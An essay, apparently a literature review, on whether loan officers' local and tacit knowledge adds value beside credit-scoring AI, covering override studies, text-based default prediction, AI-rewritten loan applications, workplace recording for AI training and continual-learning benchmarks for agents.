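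The company shows each officer's approvals on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had approved fewer loans than usual by that time of day made less profitable decisions, presumably because they hurried or lowered their standards to catch up. Officers may have had trouble with loans from remote areas because they seldom travelled there to check on the employees who take applications, who sometimes have reason to hide a borrower's problems.

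Chen and colleagues interpret loan officers' requests for documents the AI had already processed as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better. One officer told them that ten years of experience gave officers better judgment than the model. Chen and colleagues interpret the officers' poor results with borrowers who had other loans in the same way. A simpler explanation is that these borrowers' finances are complicated and the AI handles complicated figures better.

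These features explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution, even with the month, the borrower's industry and the officer's identity added. A manager who knew everything in the table would still have little idea which overrides to trust.

### Counting defaults as well as approvals

Until mid-2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, and the number of loans they approved mattered most. On 1 July it began to give equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans each officer had approved over the previous 12 months.

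After the change, family support and business prospects added much more to the officers' results, and the harm from hometown ties mostly disappeared. This makes sense if officers could already judge borrowers from their own province but had lacked a reason to be strict with them. The new rule also strengthens the incentive to learn about borrowers, as BancoEstado's bonuses do. That incentive is weak in Stein's model.

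But officers also did worse at peak hours and around holidays, though these times had made little difference before, and re-checking the AI's work did more harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who answered for defaults trusted the AI less and tired themselves out by thinking harder. Being behind on the day's approvals also did more harm, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation.

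The company introduced the rule for everybody at once, so other changes could explain some of this. Around the same time, it separated the officers' department from the one that recruits borrowers. Chen and colleagues also had to leave out outstanding loans, which probably removed more of the later ones. They compared how much each feature mattered before and after July, but did not show whether the officers earned the company more in total under the new rule.

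### Suppliers with a slider

With a randomised experiment, researchers don't have to imagine what the AI would have earned. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports one run with Credit2B, a company that rates business customers for their suppliers. Suppliers often let customers pay after delivery, which amounts to a short, interest-free loan. Credit2B uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay on time, and recommends a credit limit based on that prediction. At the end of November 2018, it gave about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, an on-screen slider that let them use their own knowledge to raise or lower the recommended limit. The suppliers did not know they were part of an experiment.

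Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, the share of their loans that became late fell by 13% more than the other suppliers' share did. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate company, also improved by almost 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

Nearly all the improvement came from private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no clear difference for private firms with an account or for publicly traded companies. Firms without an account made up only about a tenth of the records on private firms in one of the study's main comparisons. Costello and colleagues infer that lending models already used what the other firms revealed online. If so, the suppliers had useful private information mainly about customers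 with little information online.

Knowing a customer for a long time mattered less than research on relationship lending would suggest. Suppliers adjusted the credit limits more for newer customers than for long-standing ones. They told Costello and colleagues that they investigate new customers thoroughly, while the model has few past transactions from those customers to learn from. Late payment fell by similar amounts in both groups.

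The slider made late payment more common among customers who bought from many competing suppliers. But the increase in orders was also about 68% larger for suppliers with the slider, though this estimate is very imprecise. These suppliers may have accepted slower payment to win sales. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so a supplier could be wise to overrule it even if its prediction was right. The supplier would then be adding a goal that the model's designers left out, which requires no private knowledge of the customer.

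The experiment was short, and it compared more discretion with less, because the other suppliers could still depart from the model to some extent. Costello and colleagues also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, so the result about social media is less certain than the overall improvement.

### What officers read and what they hear

The slider experiment could not show exactly what the suppliers knew. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) distinguishes what loan officers learn from a file and what they learn in conversation. The data cover more than 30,000 small-business loans that another Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015. This lender had no scoring model and charged all its borrowers about the same interest rate, so an officer mainly decided how much to lend. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random.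 Each officer saw a file of recorded facts and could phone the applicant to find out more. Liu could see everything in the file.

Liu first trained a model to predict repayment from the files, then used it to shift larger loans towards safer applicants. This would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38% on loans not used in training.

Liu then trained a separate model to imitate each officer by predicting from an applicant's file how much that officer would lend. Suppose the model predicts that an officer will lend 50,000 yuan, but she phones the applicant and lends 60,000. The extra 10,000 yuan may reflect something she heard, or only her mood that day. If it reflected only her mood, it would not help predict how the loan turned out. Liu found that these differences strongly predicted loan outcomes, which is close to passing the test that Alur and colleagues use for private information.

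The same officers who learned well from phone calls were poor at reading files. In Liu's model, 147 recorded facts helped to predict repayment, but each officer used only 25 to 56 of them. Officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a large fall in cash flow, and lent too little to applicants who had them. About 28% of borrowers who defaulted had such a figure in their file, but so did 16% of those who repaid.

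However, officers learned more by phone after they saw an alarming figure. Liu's explanation is that a call takes time, and asking about a strange figure is more likely to change the decision than asking about an ordinary one. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that officers added more when they explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow. In both studies, good questions came partly from hard information. So a model that reads the file better than an officer does could make her interviews more useful by picking out what to ask about.

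### When to disagree with an accurate algorithm

In studies of people working with AI, the two together usually do worse than the better of them alone. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, report an exception from a field experiment in which human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and either saw the reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation or did not. In all four conditions, the evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone.

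Lu explained to ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already very accurate, so evaluators were usually right to follow it. The improvement came from a few cases in which they corrected a mistake, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators were best at choosing when to disagree if the algorithm's reasons did not fit together. For example, it might recommend a refusal while listing mostly reassuring facts about the applicant. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. The main benefit was that they refused fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would not.

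An evaluator can notice that an algorithm's reasons contradict each other without knowing the applicant's town. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, also found that people could improve on an algorithm without extra knowledge of the borrower. LendingClub, an American online lender, picked some borrowers at random for human review after its algorithm had set their interest rates. Reviewed borrowers ended up with higher rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles, and the increases helped predict who would default. Woo and colleagues think the reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. If they are right, a lender might get a similar benefit from a second AI built differently.

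An AI's explanations help only if people look at them. In the experiments in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people whose bonuses depended on repayment wanted the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or when Chan hid the demographic information, so they may have preferred not to know how demographics affected the prediction. Paying people for good results can therefore discourage them from looking at information that would show them when to disagree with the AI.

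### From scoring models to language-model agents

People seem to add most where a model has little data, as with the suppliers' private customers without social media. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes a similar result outside lending, from an experiment by Kesavan and colleagues at an American chain of car-parts shops. Letting people adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, and by more for parts with a shorter sales history. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, proposes that car lenders keep human underwriters as protection against events missing from a model's training data. People would then be most valuable in unusual years, and a study of a single ordinary year would miss that value.

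A person can also be useful to a bank without improving its decisions. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large European savings bank in which customers were more willing to follow AI-based investment advice when a human adviser had the final say. The adviser increased customers' trust in the advice without making it better.

All the lending models in these studies calculate scores from data that others have collected. None of them can phone an applicant, ask why her debts have doubled and follow up on a vague answer. A current language-model agent can, so comparisons with scoring models probably overstate what people would add beside today's AI, especially in the case of the Zhejiang officers, whose best soft information came from half-hour conversations with strangers. Lenders are already automating some of the work that people used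 to do after the algorithm had run. LendingClub's chief technology officer told FinAi News that AI does an increasing share of its income and address checks, which could take more than 24 hours by hand.

The evidence about people's weaknesses should stay relevant for longer, because officers will still get tired before a holiday and go easy on people from home, however good the model is. Careless overrides will also do more harm as models improve, because an override is more likely to replace a good recommendation with a worse one. A language model may have its own weaknesses as an interviewer. For example, it might give too much weight to a well-told story about a supportive son, or applicants might learn which stories work and repeat them.

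The Zhejiang lender already assigns applications at random, so it is well placed to test this. It could have a language model conduct half of the interviews, give both sets of notes to the same decision-maker, and compare how the loans turn out.

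## Can soft information be turned into data?

If a bank could turn its loan officers' impressions into data, which economists call hardening soft information, a model could use them and the officers would lose part of their advantage. A bank can record the signal itself, find a hard substitute for it, or have someone write down an impression, and each method loses something different.

### Film the meeting, follow the money or write a note

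The bank could film its meeting with the business owner who asks for more time to repay and does not seem himself. A video would capture his posture and the odd rhythm of his speech without anyone having to describe them. But the bank would also need films of earlier meetings to show how he usually behaves. To learn which changes matter, a model would need films of many other borrowers and a record of who repaid. The film would leave out what the shopkeeper next door told the bank manager, and clients might behave differently in front of a camera.

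The bank could instead look for a hard substitute, meaning a recorded fact that predicts the same outcome. If the owner is anxious because his largest customer has left, his invoices and incoming payments will show the loss, perhaps weeks before he looks worried. FinRegLab's *Transforming Small Business Credit* notes that researchers have tested electronic cash-flow data in models for small-business loans, using records from two online lenders. But the bank loses the reason behind the figures. A missing deposit looks the same whether the customer has gone bankrupt or has only changed the day it pays. Payment records also don't show that the owner is thinking of selling the business, and a firm that deals in cash leaves few records.

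New data can help more than a new model. In a presentation published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, Xia describes a bank that adopted machine learning first and large new sources of data later. Machine learning alone reduced unclassified credit ratings by 1.6 percentage points. With the new data, the reduction reached 3.6 points.

Finally, the bank could ask the manager to write a note, as many banks already do. The note would record her judgment but leave out whatever she cannot put into words, and a reader at head office would not know how strict she is. A model might handle the second problem better than that reader. By comparing her past notes with what happened to the loans, it could learn that she calls nearly everyone honest. This would take time, because most borrowers repay and her clients would provide few defaults to learn from.

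Banks can also make soft information easier to pass on without turning it into data. He, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Investing in Lending Technology*, found that banks' spending on communication technology was associated with a better ability to produce and transmit soft information, while spending on software was associated with a better ability to process hard information.

### Models that read officers' reports

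Two studies tested how much written impressions add to a model that already has hard data. Both measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,460 short-term loans that a Chinese bank made to small businesses in 2008 and 2009. Loan officers had visited the borrowers and written reports on their general impression of the borrower, the borrower's intention to repay, and the firm's assets and debts. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict default from the hard data alone, the reports alone, and both together. They also had ChatGPT list the reasons in each report to expect repayment and to fear default, and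 repeated the test with those lists.

*The value of text for small business default prediction* (Stevenson, Mues and Bravo, 2021) used far more data, 60,000 loans from a South American lender whose officers also usually visited applicants. The table gives results for loans that were not used to train the models.

| Loans and text | Hard data only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, officers' own reports | 0.616 | 0.629 | 0.667 |
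| The same loans, reports reworked by ChatGPT | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.710 |
| Stevenson and colleagues, new customers | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Stevenson and colleagues, existing customers | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

In both studies, the officers' reports predicted default when used alone. Adding them to the hard data improved predictions only at the Chinese bank, where the hard data were poor. The South American lender's hard data were already good, and the reports added nothing overall, though they seemed to help slightly with existing customers when the officer had written more than about 250 words. This suggests that written impressions are most useful where records are limited. Similarly, the suppliers with a slider did best with customers who had no social media accounts.

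The Chinese result is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 60 of the borrowers defaulted, so the test loans included about 18 defaulters, and a few different outcomes could have changed the scores noticeably. The ranking also depends on the measure used. On a measure that focuses on identifying the rare defaulters, the model with the officers' own reports scored 0.203, compared with 0.099 with ChatGPT's versions and 0.086 with hard data alone.

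ChatGPT had no first-hand observations of the borrowers to add, so it probably helped by pointing out risks that the officers had played down. In the officers' reports, the 15 most influential phrases all lowered the predicted risk, including "good impression" and "strong willingness". One officer praised a borrower's cooperation and explained away several late credit card payments by saying he was busy. ChatGPT listed the late payments as a reason for concern, and the borrower defaulted. Its lists of risks were much more useful to the model than its lists of strengths. But Wu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT also reduced differences in wording between safe and risky borrowers, which may be why it did worse at picking out defaulters.

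These gains do not measure tacit knowledge, because late card payments and unsold stock are ordinary facts that the bank could have collected on a form. The influence of phrases such as "good impression" suggests that the gains also reflect some of the officers' judgment, but neither study separates the effect of that judgment from the effect of the ordinary facts.

A bank can also lose written information by asking for less of it. In 2014, the South American lender changed how its officers collected assessments, and the average report on a new customer shrank from about 185 words to 37. For those customers, the text model did no better than guessing.

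### American banks and distant borrowers

If hard data can replace an officer's local knowledge, banks with AI should be able to lend farther from their branches. Piao, Wang and Weng tested this in *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, a Census Bureau working paper first issued in 2025. They linked a confidential survey of technology use to banks' small-business loans and found that banks that used AI more also lent significantly more to distant borrowers. Cloud systems, other software and hardware had no similar effect, so the explanation is probably not just that modern banks lend over longer distances.

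Banks that adopt AI may still differ from others in ways that affect their lending. For example, a bank that already plans to expand might buy AI for that purpose. In an earlier version of the paper, Piao and colleagues addressed this with an instrument, a factor that makes a bank more likely to adopt AI but should not otherwise affect its lending. They used the bank's closeness to companies that sell AI. If banks near these companies adopted more AI and also lent farther away, AI was probably the cause. However, the test would be misleading if AI companies cluster where banks are expanding anyway. Piao and colleagues do not mention the instrument in the current abstract, which the Census Bureau posted in September 2026.

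Other results changed too. In the earlier version, 14% of banks used AI in 2017 and 43% did in 2019, while the current version gives an average of 11% from 2017 to 2022. In both versions, banks with more AI had fewer defaults among distant borrowers. But they charged these borrowers lower interest rates in the earlier version and higher rates in the current one. So the evidence on defaults looks more consistent than the evidence on whether borrowers got a better deal.

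Piao and colleagues conclude that the banks' gains in hard information seem to have outweighed their losses in soft information. The lower default rate supports this, but it would not show whether the banks also turned down good firms whose strengths do not appear in records.

### Italian banks before and during the pandemic

A long relationship with a bank may give a firm an unspoken promise of help in a bad year, as well as a banker who knows it well. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) studies how banks that use AI to assess borrowers treat their long-standing clients. At the start of 2019, nine of the 124 Italian banks in the data used AI this way, and five more had started by the end of 2020. The study covers 170,645 firms that each borrowed from at least two banks, so the researchers could compare loans that different banks made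 to the same firm in the same quarter. A firm's own need for money therefore could not explain the differences.

In 2019, credit from banks without AI grew more slowly and cost more for long-standing clients, as one would expect if those clients found it hard to leave. During the pandemic, long relationships began to help. According to a summary by Gambacorta and colleagues, the effect of doubling a relationship's length shifted in the firm's favour compared with normal times, by 1.36 percentage points for quarterly loan growth and 0.09 percentage points for the interest rate.

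The banks with AI treated long-standing clients much the same in both years. In 2019 they gave these clients better terms than other banks did, with credit growing at least 1.2% faster for a relationship of the same length. In 2020 they offered no extra help, while the other banks improved their terms only enough to catch up. Clients of the AI banks missed that improvement, but they had not paid for it through worse terms before the crisis.

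The AI banks responded more than other banks to each firm's own results. When a firm's yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar charges were €0.8 million higher, its loans from AI banks grew 1.0% more in a quarter, compared with 0.4% more at other banks. Its interest rate fell by 0.35 percentage points at AI banks and 0.13 at the others. This helps a firm that is doing well, but a sound restaurant that has to close during a lockdown may need a bank that looks past that year's earnings.

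A longer relationship with its main lender raised a firm's term loans by about 5% during the crisis, but by only 2% if the firm got half its credit from a main lender with AI. AI made less difference to investment. The same increase in relationship length raised investment by 24 percentage points of the firm's assets without AI and by 22 points with it.

Ruzzier (2025), an economist at the Banco de España who discussed the paper at a conference, doubts that AI is the cause. Large banks are more likely to use AI, and they rely less on relationships, so the study may have measured the effect of bank size. Another problem is that state guarantees covered much of the lending in the pandemic, and research elsewhere suggests that firms with long relationships were more likely to get them. If banks without AI steered guaranteed loans to old clients, those loans could account for some of the apparent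 benefit of the relationship. The comparison also leaves out firms with only one bank, which probably depend most on their banker.

Ruzzier also points out that the study does not show how AI would produce the result. The AI banks may have applied the same rules in good and bad years, or they may have used current data to tell whether a firm's problem was temporary or lasting. Only the second explanation would mean that data had replaced some of what a banker knows. And if a bank helped long-standing clients because it had in effect promised to, better data about those clients would not replace that promise.

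### When borrowers can fake the signal

Even if a bank hardens a signal successfully, the signal may not last, because borrowers have a reason to imitate whatever gets them a loan. The economist Michael Spence described the general mechanism in the 1970s. A signal separates good borrowers from bad ones only if sending it is worthwhile for the good and too costly for the bad. If B is what the loan is worth to a borrower, this requires:

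cost to a good borrower < B < cost to a bad borrower

For example, suppose 60 of 100 applicants would repay. Of these, 90% write a clear, detailed letter, while only 30% of the other 40 applicants do. A lender who receives a good letter can work out the chance that its writer will repay:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 82%

Now suppose AI writes a good letter for anyone who asks. All 100 applicants send one, and the chance falls back to 60%, which the lender knew before reading any letters. Honest applicants cannot avoid this problem by writing their own letters, because a clumsy letter would make them look worse than everyone else.

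*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) uses loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to each other. Borrowers described themselves and their plans in their own words, and about 35% of those who got loans defaulted. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions to be clearer and to make the borrowers sound trustworthy. People then rated a sample without knowing which descriptions had been rewritten. Their willingness to lend was about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale for the rewritten versions.

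Cong and colleagues then trained a model to act as the lender and tested it in three situations. With hard data alone, the best model had an AUC of 0.741 and earned a 14.4% return.

| Situation | AUC with text | Lender's return | Rate of approving borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers write for themselves | 0.750 | 23.9% | 6.8% |
| ChatGPT rewrites, lender does not adapt | 0.742 | 14.5% | 15.1% |
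| ChatGPT rewrites, lender retrains on the new texts | 0.750 | 20.6% | 12.2% |

When the lender did not adapt, the text became almost worthless. The rewritten descriptions were more alike, which made it harder to tell borrowers apart. Retraining recovered much of the loss. Cong and colleagues attribute this mainly to heavier reliance on hard data, but by their measure the text also regained value, adding 6.2 percentage points to the return, compared with 9.5 originally. This seems reasonable, because ChatGPT changed the style more than the facts. For example, one borrower's description still gave a monthly income of $1,920 and expenses of $1,550 after the rewrite.

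Part of the 9.5 points may come from a better model rather than the text, because Cong and colleagues used one type of model for hard data alone and another for hard data with text. The rewriting was also fairly honest, whereas real applicants could ask an AI to invent a supportive family or a new contract. Human lenders might adapt less well. A version of the model that imitated Prosper's real lenders earned only 6.2% at first, and 2.1% once all the borrowers used ChatGPT and the model had retrained on the new texts.

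Each borrower still gains by using ChatGPT, whatever the others do, and it costs almost nothing, so Cong and colleagues expect everyone to use it. Approval rates then fall back to roughly where they started, and lenders have less information than before.

Other signals should stay informative for longer if they are harder to fake. To invent a large customer, a firm would need someone to send it real money every month, and it would be committing fraud. Officers' notes fall in between. An officer who wants her clients' loans approved could learn that the phrase "good impression" raises a model's scores and start using it for everyone.

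The bank manager's unease is harder to game because it is tacit. A client cannot easily rehearse the right posture if neither he nor the manager knows which details she responds to. Hardening her unease into data can remove that protection, because it produces a fixed rule that thousands of applicants can test. Even if the bank keeps its model secret, applicants and their paid advisers can still test it by comparing who got a loan and who did not.

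### Recording people at work

Companies outside banking are also trying to capture what their employees know but have not written down. In April 2026, Reuters reported that Meta would record its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. Employees could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). A spokesperson told LeadDev that agents need real examples of how people use computers, such as how they navigate drop-down menus (*Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026).

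Such recordings show what people do, but often not why. If a loan officer opens a file, waits four minutes and lowers the credit limit, the recording does not show whether she was thinking about the borrower's debts, talking to a colleague or taking a break. It also leaves out her visit to the firm that morning. The customer-support assistant was easier to train because its developer had complete written conversations and knew how each one ended.

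The lender in Zhejiang has an unusually good record for this purpose because the officers Chen and colleagues studied there wrote down their reasons. A new model could train on every override and learn which kinds of reason are reliable, in which case the officers would be helping to train their own replacement.

Meta's employees had the same worry. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’* notes that the recording began shortly before reported layoffs. An employee whose unwritten knowledge makes her hard to replace gives up some of that advantage whenever she works on a recorded computer, and her salary may not rise in return.

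More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's employee-tracking programme. By June, Meta had told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a BBC report cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Later that month, the company paused the programme after it exposed sensitive data to employees across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company see it*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended. The resistance supports Drago and Laine's point that people may refuse to let anyone collect their knowledge even when the technology works. But Meta's security failure also played a part, so the case does not show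 that a more careful employer would have had to stop.

Employees may also fear that their managers will use recordings to judge them. Meta said that it used the data only for training. But Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses an AI system to judge staff by scoring their calls with customers against more than 50 criteria, and staff and unions have objected to the surveillance, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). Such scoring could spoil the calls as training data. If an adviser gets points for expressing sympathy, she will probably express it on every call, and a model trained on the recordings would learn to satisfy the criteria, even if that doesn't calm a grieving client.

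AI companies also pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and other professionals to write worked examples, such as a loan application with a decision and the reasons for it. The experts agree to this and can explain what a screen recording leaves out. But they can write down only the reasons they are aware of, and an example written for a stranger is likely to leave out details about the specific town and client. A banker could explain in general how to respond when a borrower seems evasive, but she would have much more trouble writing an example that teaches a model to notice when a particular borrower she has known for years is being evasive.

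## Can AI learn local knowledge as fast as it changes?

A record of what people know starts to go out of date immediately. Suppose a bank trains a model in January on every note one of its managers has written. In March, one of her clients loses his largest customer, and she hears about it the same week. The model will rate the client as if he still had that customer until it receives the new information. Sceptics such as Streetwise Professor see this as a reason AI cannot replace people on the spot. Whether they are right depends on what an AI system can learn after its training ends.

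Researchers call this continual learning, which means improving from experience after deployment without losing earlier knowledge.

### Input, notes and weights

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it act, for example by reading files, sending messages or running programs. It can store new information in its input, in notes outside the model, or in its weights.

The input, or context, is the text the model reads before it answers. If the bank adds this morning's memo about the lost customer, the model can use it at once. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It also works with examples. A model that reads twenty of the manager's past decisions may pick up some of her habits even if nobody describes them. But the input has a maximum length, and the model loses it when the session ends. During a long job, the software usually replaces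 the older part of the input with a summary, a process engineers call compaction.

The agent can also write notes and read them in later sessions. Some are facts, such as the date the customer left. Others are skills, which are reusable instructions for tasks like checking whether a restaurant's winter losses are normal. People can read, correct and delete these notes. But notes hold only what someone has put into words, so they don't solve the problem Polanyi described. An agent that had learned to recognise a nervous client might be no better than the manager at writing down how it does so.

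Further training changes a model's weights, which can hold patterns nobody has stated, as the customer-support assistant's weights did. This training usually takes many examples, and a bank can't easily remove one client's details from the weights afterwards.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents, covers all of this with one rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the agent keeps outside them, e is its latest experience, and U is the procedure that uses e to update θ or s. After a meeting with the business owner, e might be a transcript of what he said. U could add a line to the agent's notes, which changes only s, or train the model on the transcript, which changes θ.

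Changing θ can make the model worse at what it learned earlier. A neural network uses the same weights for many things, so adjusting them to fit new examples may overwrite older patterns. For example, a model that trains for a month on loans to fishing firms may get worse at judging loans to cafés. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Partial remedies include mixing old examples into the new training, discouraging changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and training a small set of extra weights while leaving the original ones alone.

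*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combines quick notes with slower training. When the agent fails at a task, a language model reads the record of the failure and within seconds writes an instruction, such as "always verify a file path before reading". The software trains the agent's weights later, while the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. This training uses only tasks from after the latest instructions took effect, because otherwise it would penalise the agent for mistakes that the instructions had already fixed.

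Xia and colleagues tested the agent on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. The full method raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 from 21.4% to 40.6%, about the same as the stronger GPT-5.2 achieved without it. Written instructions alone improved accuracy by at most a relative 32%, which would take Kimi-K2.5 only to about 28%. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from the weight updates.

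Agents with fixed weights can also lose abilities. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, when researchers gave agents more tools, skills and specialist helper agents, some did worse on tasks they had already solved. The largest loss was 34.7% on the benchmark's measure. Presumably, an agent with more options is more likely to pick the wrong one.

### Facts that lose half their value in a month

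An invented example shows why it matters where an agent keeps its knowledge. Suppose that facts about a town lose half their value every 30 days, as firms hire, close and change suppliers. After t days, a fact is worth 2^(−t/30) of its original value. A bank that retrains its model every 90 days has fresh facts on the first day and facts worth an eighth as much on the last. The average over the 90 days is:

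(1/90) ∫₀⁹⁰ 2^(−t/30) dt = [30 / (90 × ln 2)] × (1 − 1/8) ≈ 0.42

So the model has on average about 42% of the facts' value. An agent that reads yesterday's notes has 2^(−1/30), or about 98%.

The 42% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the training data are up to date when the new model starts work. If preparing the data and training the model took another 90 days, the average would fall to about 5%. Retraining every week with no delay would raise the average to 92%, but keeping notes is simpler and doesn't risk catastrophic forgetting.

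The agent scores 98% only if every fact reaches its notes. If only 43% did, the agent would do no better than a model that had learned all the facts but was up to 90 days out of date. For facts like these, then, the main obstacles are getting the facts to the agent and having it use them well, rather than retraining. Whether the agent gets them depends partly on whether people will tell it. Some facts, such as the pressure in a boiler, change too fast even for daily notes.

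Patterns are harder to keep up with than facts. An agent can learn from one message that a customer has left, but it may need hundreds of examples to learn which excuses tend to come before a default. Suppose it needs 200 completed loans and a bank branch has ten a month. Learning the pattern would take 20 months, and by then the local economy might have changed. A new bank manager would also have only ten loans a month to learn from.

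### Testing whether experience helps

An agent that does well on its tenth task may have learned from the first nine, or it may have been good at such tasks all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts afresh each time. The difference in reward is the gain:

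gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(starting afresh)

To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the largest possible gain. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts afresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The benchmark has six series of 12 to 120 problems, each with something hidden to discover. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews that has obscure labels and lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering how the database works helps. Other series involve forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with predictable weaknesses.

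All 12 systems gained from experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the input gained the most, at 25.4%. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and larger model, gained 19.5%, so the most capable model doesn't always learn the most from experience.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history in the input works better than software built to manage an agent's memory. This simple method did surprisingly well, but the evidence doesn't show that it beats every memory system. With GPT-5.4, it gained 20.1%, while ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run. But Mem0, which picks out memories relevant to the current problem, gained 20.2%, and it now leads the plain history by 22.4% to 18.9% on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*.

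Plain history also had an advantage because the series were fairly short. A bank that has dealt with a town for 20 years has far more history than fits in a model's input, so a person or program has to choose what to keep.

Several of the series change partway through. After 20 questions about the database, for example, some tables get new names and some columns a new format, as might happen after a software upgrade. Agents often repeated early mistakes even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Some, including GPT-5.4 with its whole history, had almost no advantage on the first problem after a change and gained one only after practising under the new conditions. This is a serious weakness where knowledge changes quickly, because an agent that relies on outdated facts may do worse than one that treats the facts as unknown.

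### Faster, but not always better

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on building statistical models for series of related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. Each agent worked through every series twice, once with its earlier files and conversations and once without them. After a quarter of the time, agents scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale when they had this earlier work. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with it. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the differences between agents may be partly luck.

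Experience therefore mostly saved time. This matters because much of the value of local knowledge comes from having it quickly. Hayek's shipper, for example, earns his living by knowing about the empty hold before the ship leaves.

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether solving one puzzle helps with the next. An agent reads an incomplete story and asks up to 20 questions to work out what happened. After seeing the solutions to six other stories, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 37 out of 100 on a new one, compared with 24 without them. The other four models' results were consistent with no improvement. The test used only seven stories, though, and knowing how to solve one mystery may not help much with another.

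Experience can even make an agent perform worse. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes Trainee-Bench, in which an agent plays an office trainee who attends meetings, audits transactions and asks colleagues for missing information. On the second day it gets the same kinds of task with different details, plus its own notes on the first day's mistakes. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both did slightly better on hard tasks and clearly worse on easy ones. On the second day, the agents often failed at a different step from the one their notes covered. Both models are very old by now, so this result shows one way that learning can fail but is weak evidence of how often current agents fail like this.

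### Telling an agent how, or only telling it the answer

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much an agent learns from a teacher. The agent first tried a mathematical problem that required some programming. The researchers then gave it either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and set it the same problem with new numbers. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when given the explanation and code, but only 6% when given the answer alone. All seven models did worse with the answer alone, by 32 to 90 percentage points.

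The gap is this large partly because an agent that has the code only has to put in the new numbers. The researchers also counted a problem as wrong if the agent ran out of time. Still, the answer alone helped somewhat. On problems that GPT-5.4 finished under every condition, it solved 57% without help, 74% after seeing the answer to a related problem, and 96% after seeing the explanation and code.

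A bank manager may be able to teach her tacit knowledge only by giving answers. She can tell an AI agent that a client is a bad risk, but she can't write out how she knows. One such answer would probably teach the agent very little, and although thousands might teach it a lot through changes to its weights, no single branch produces that many.

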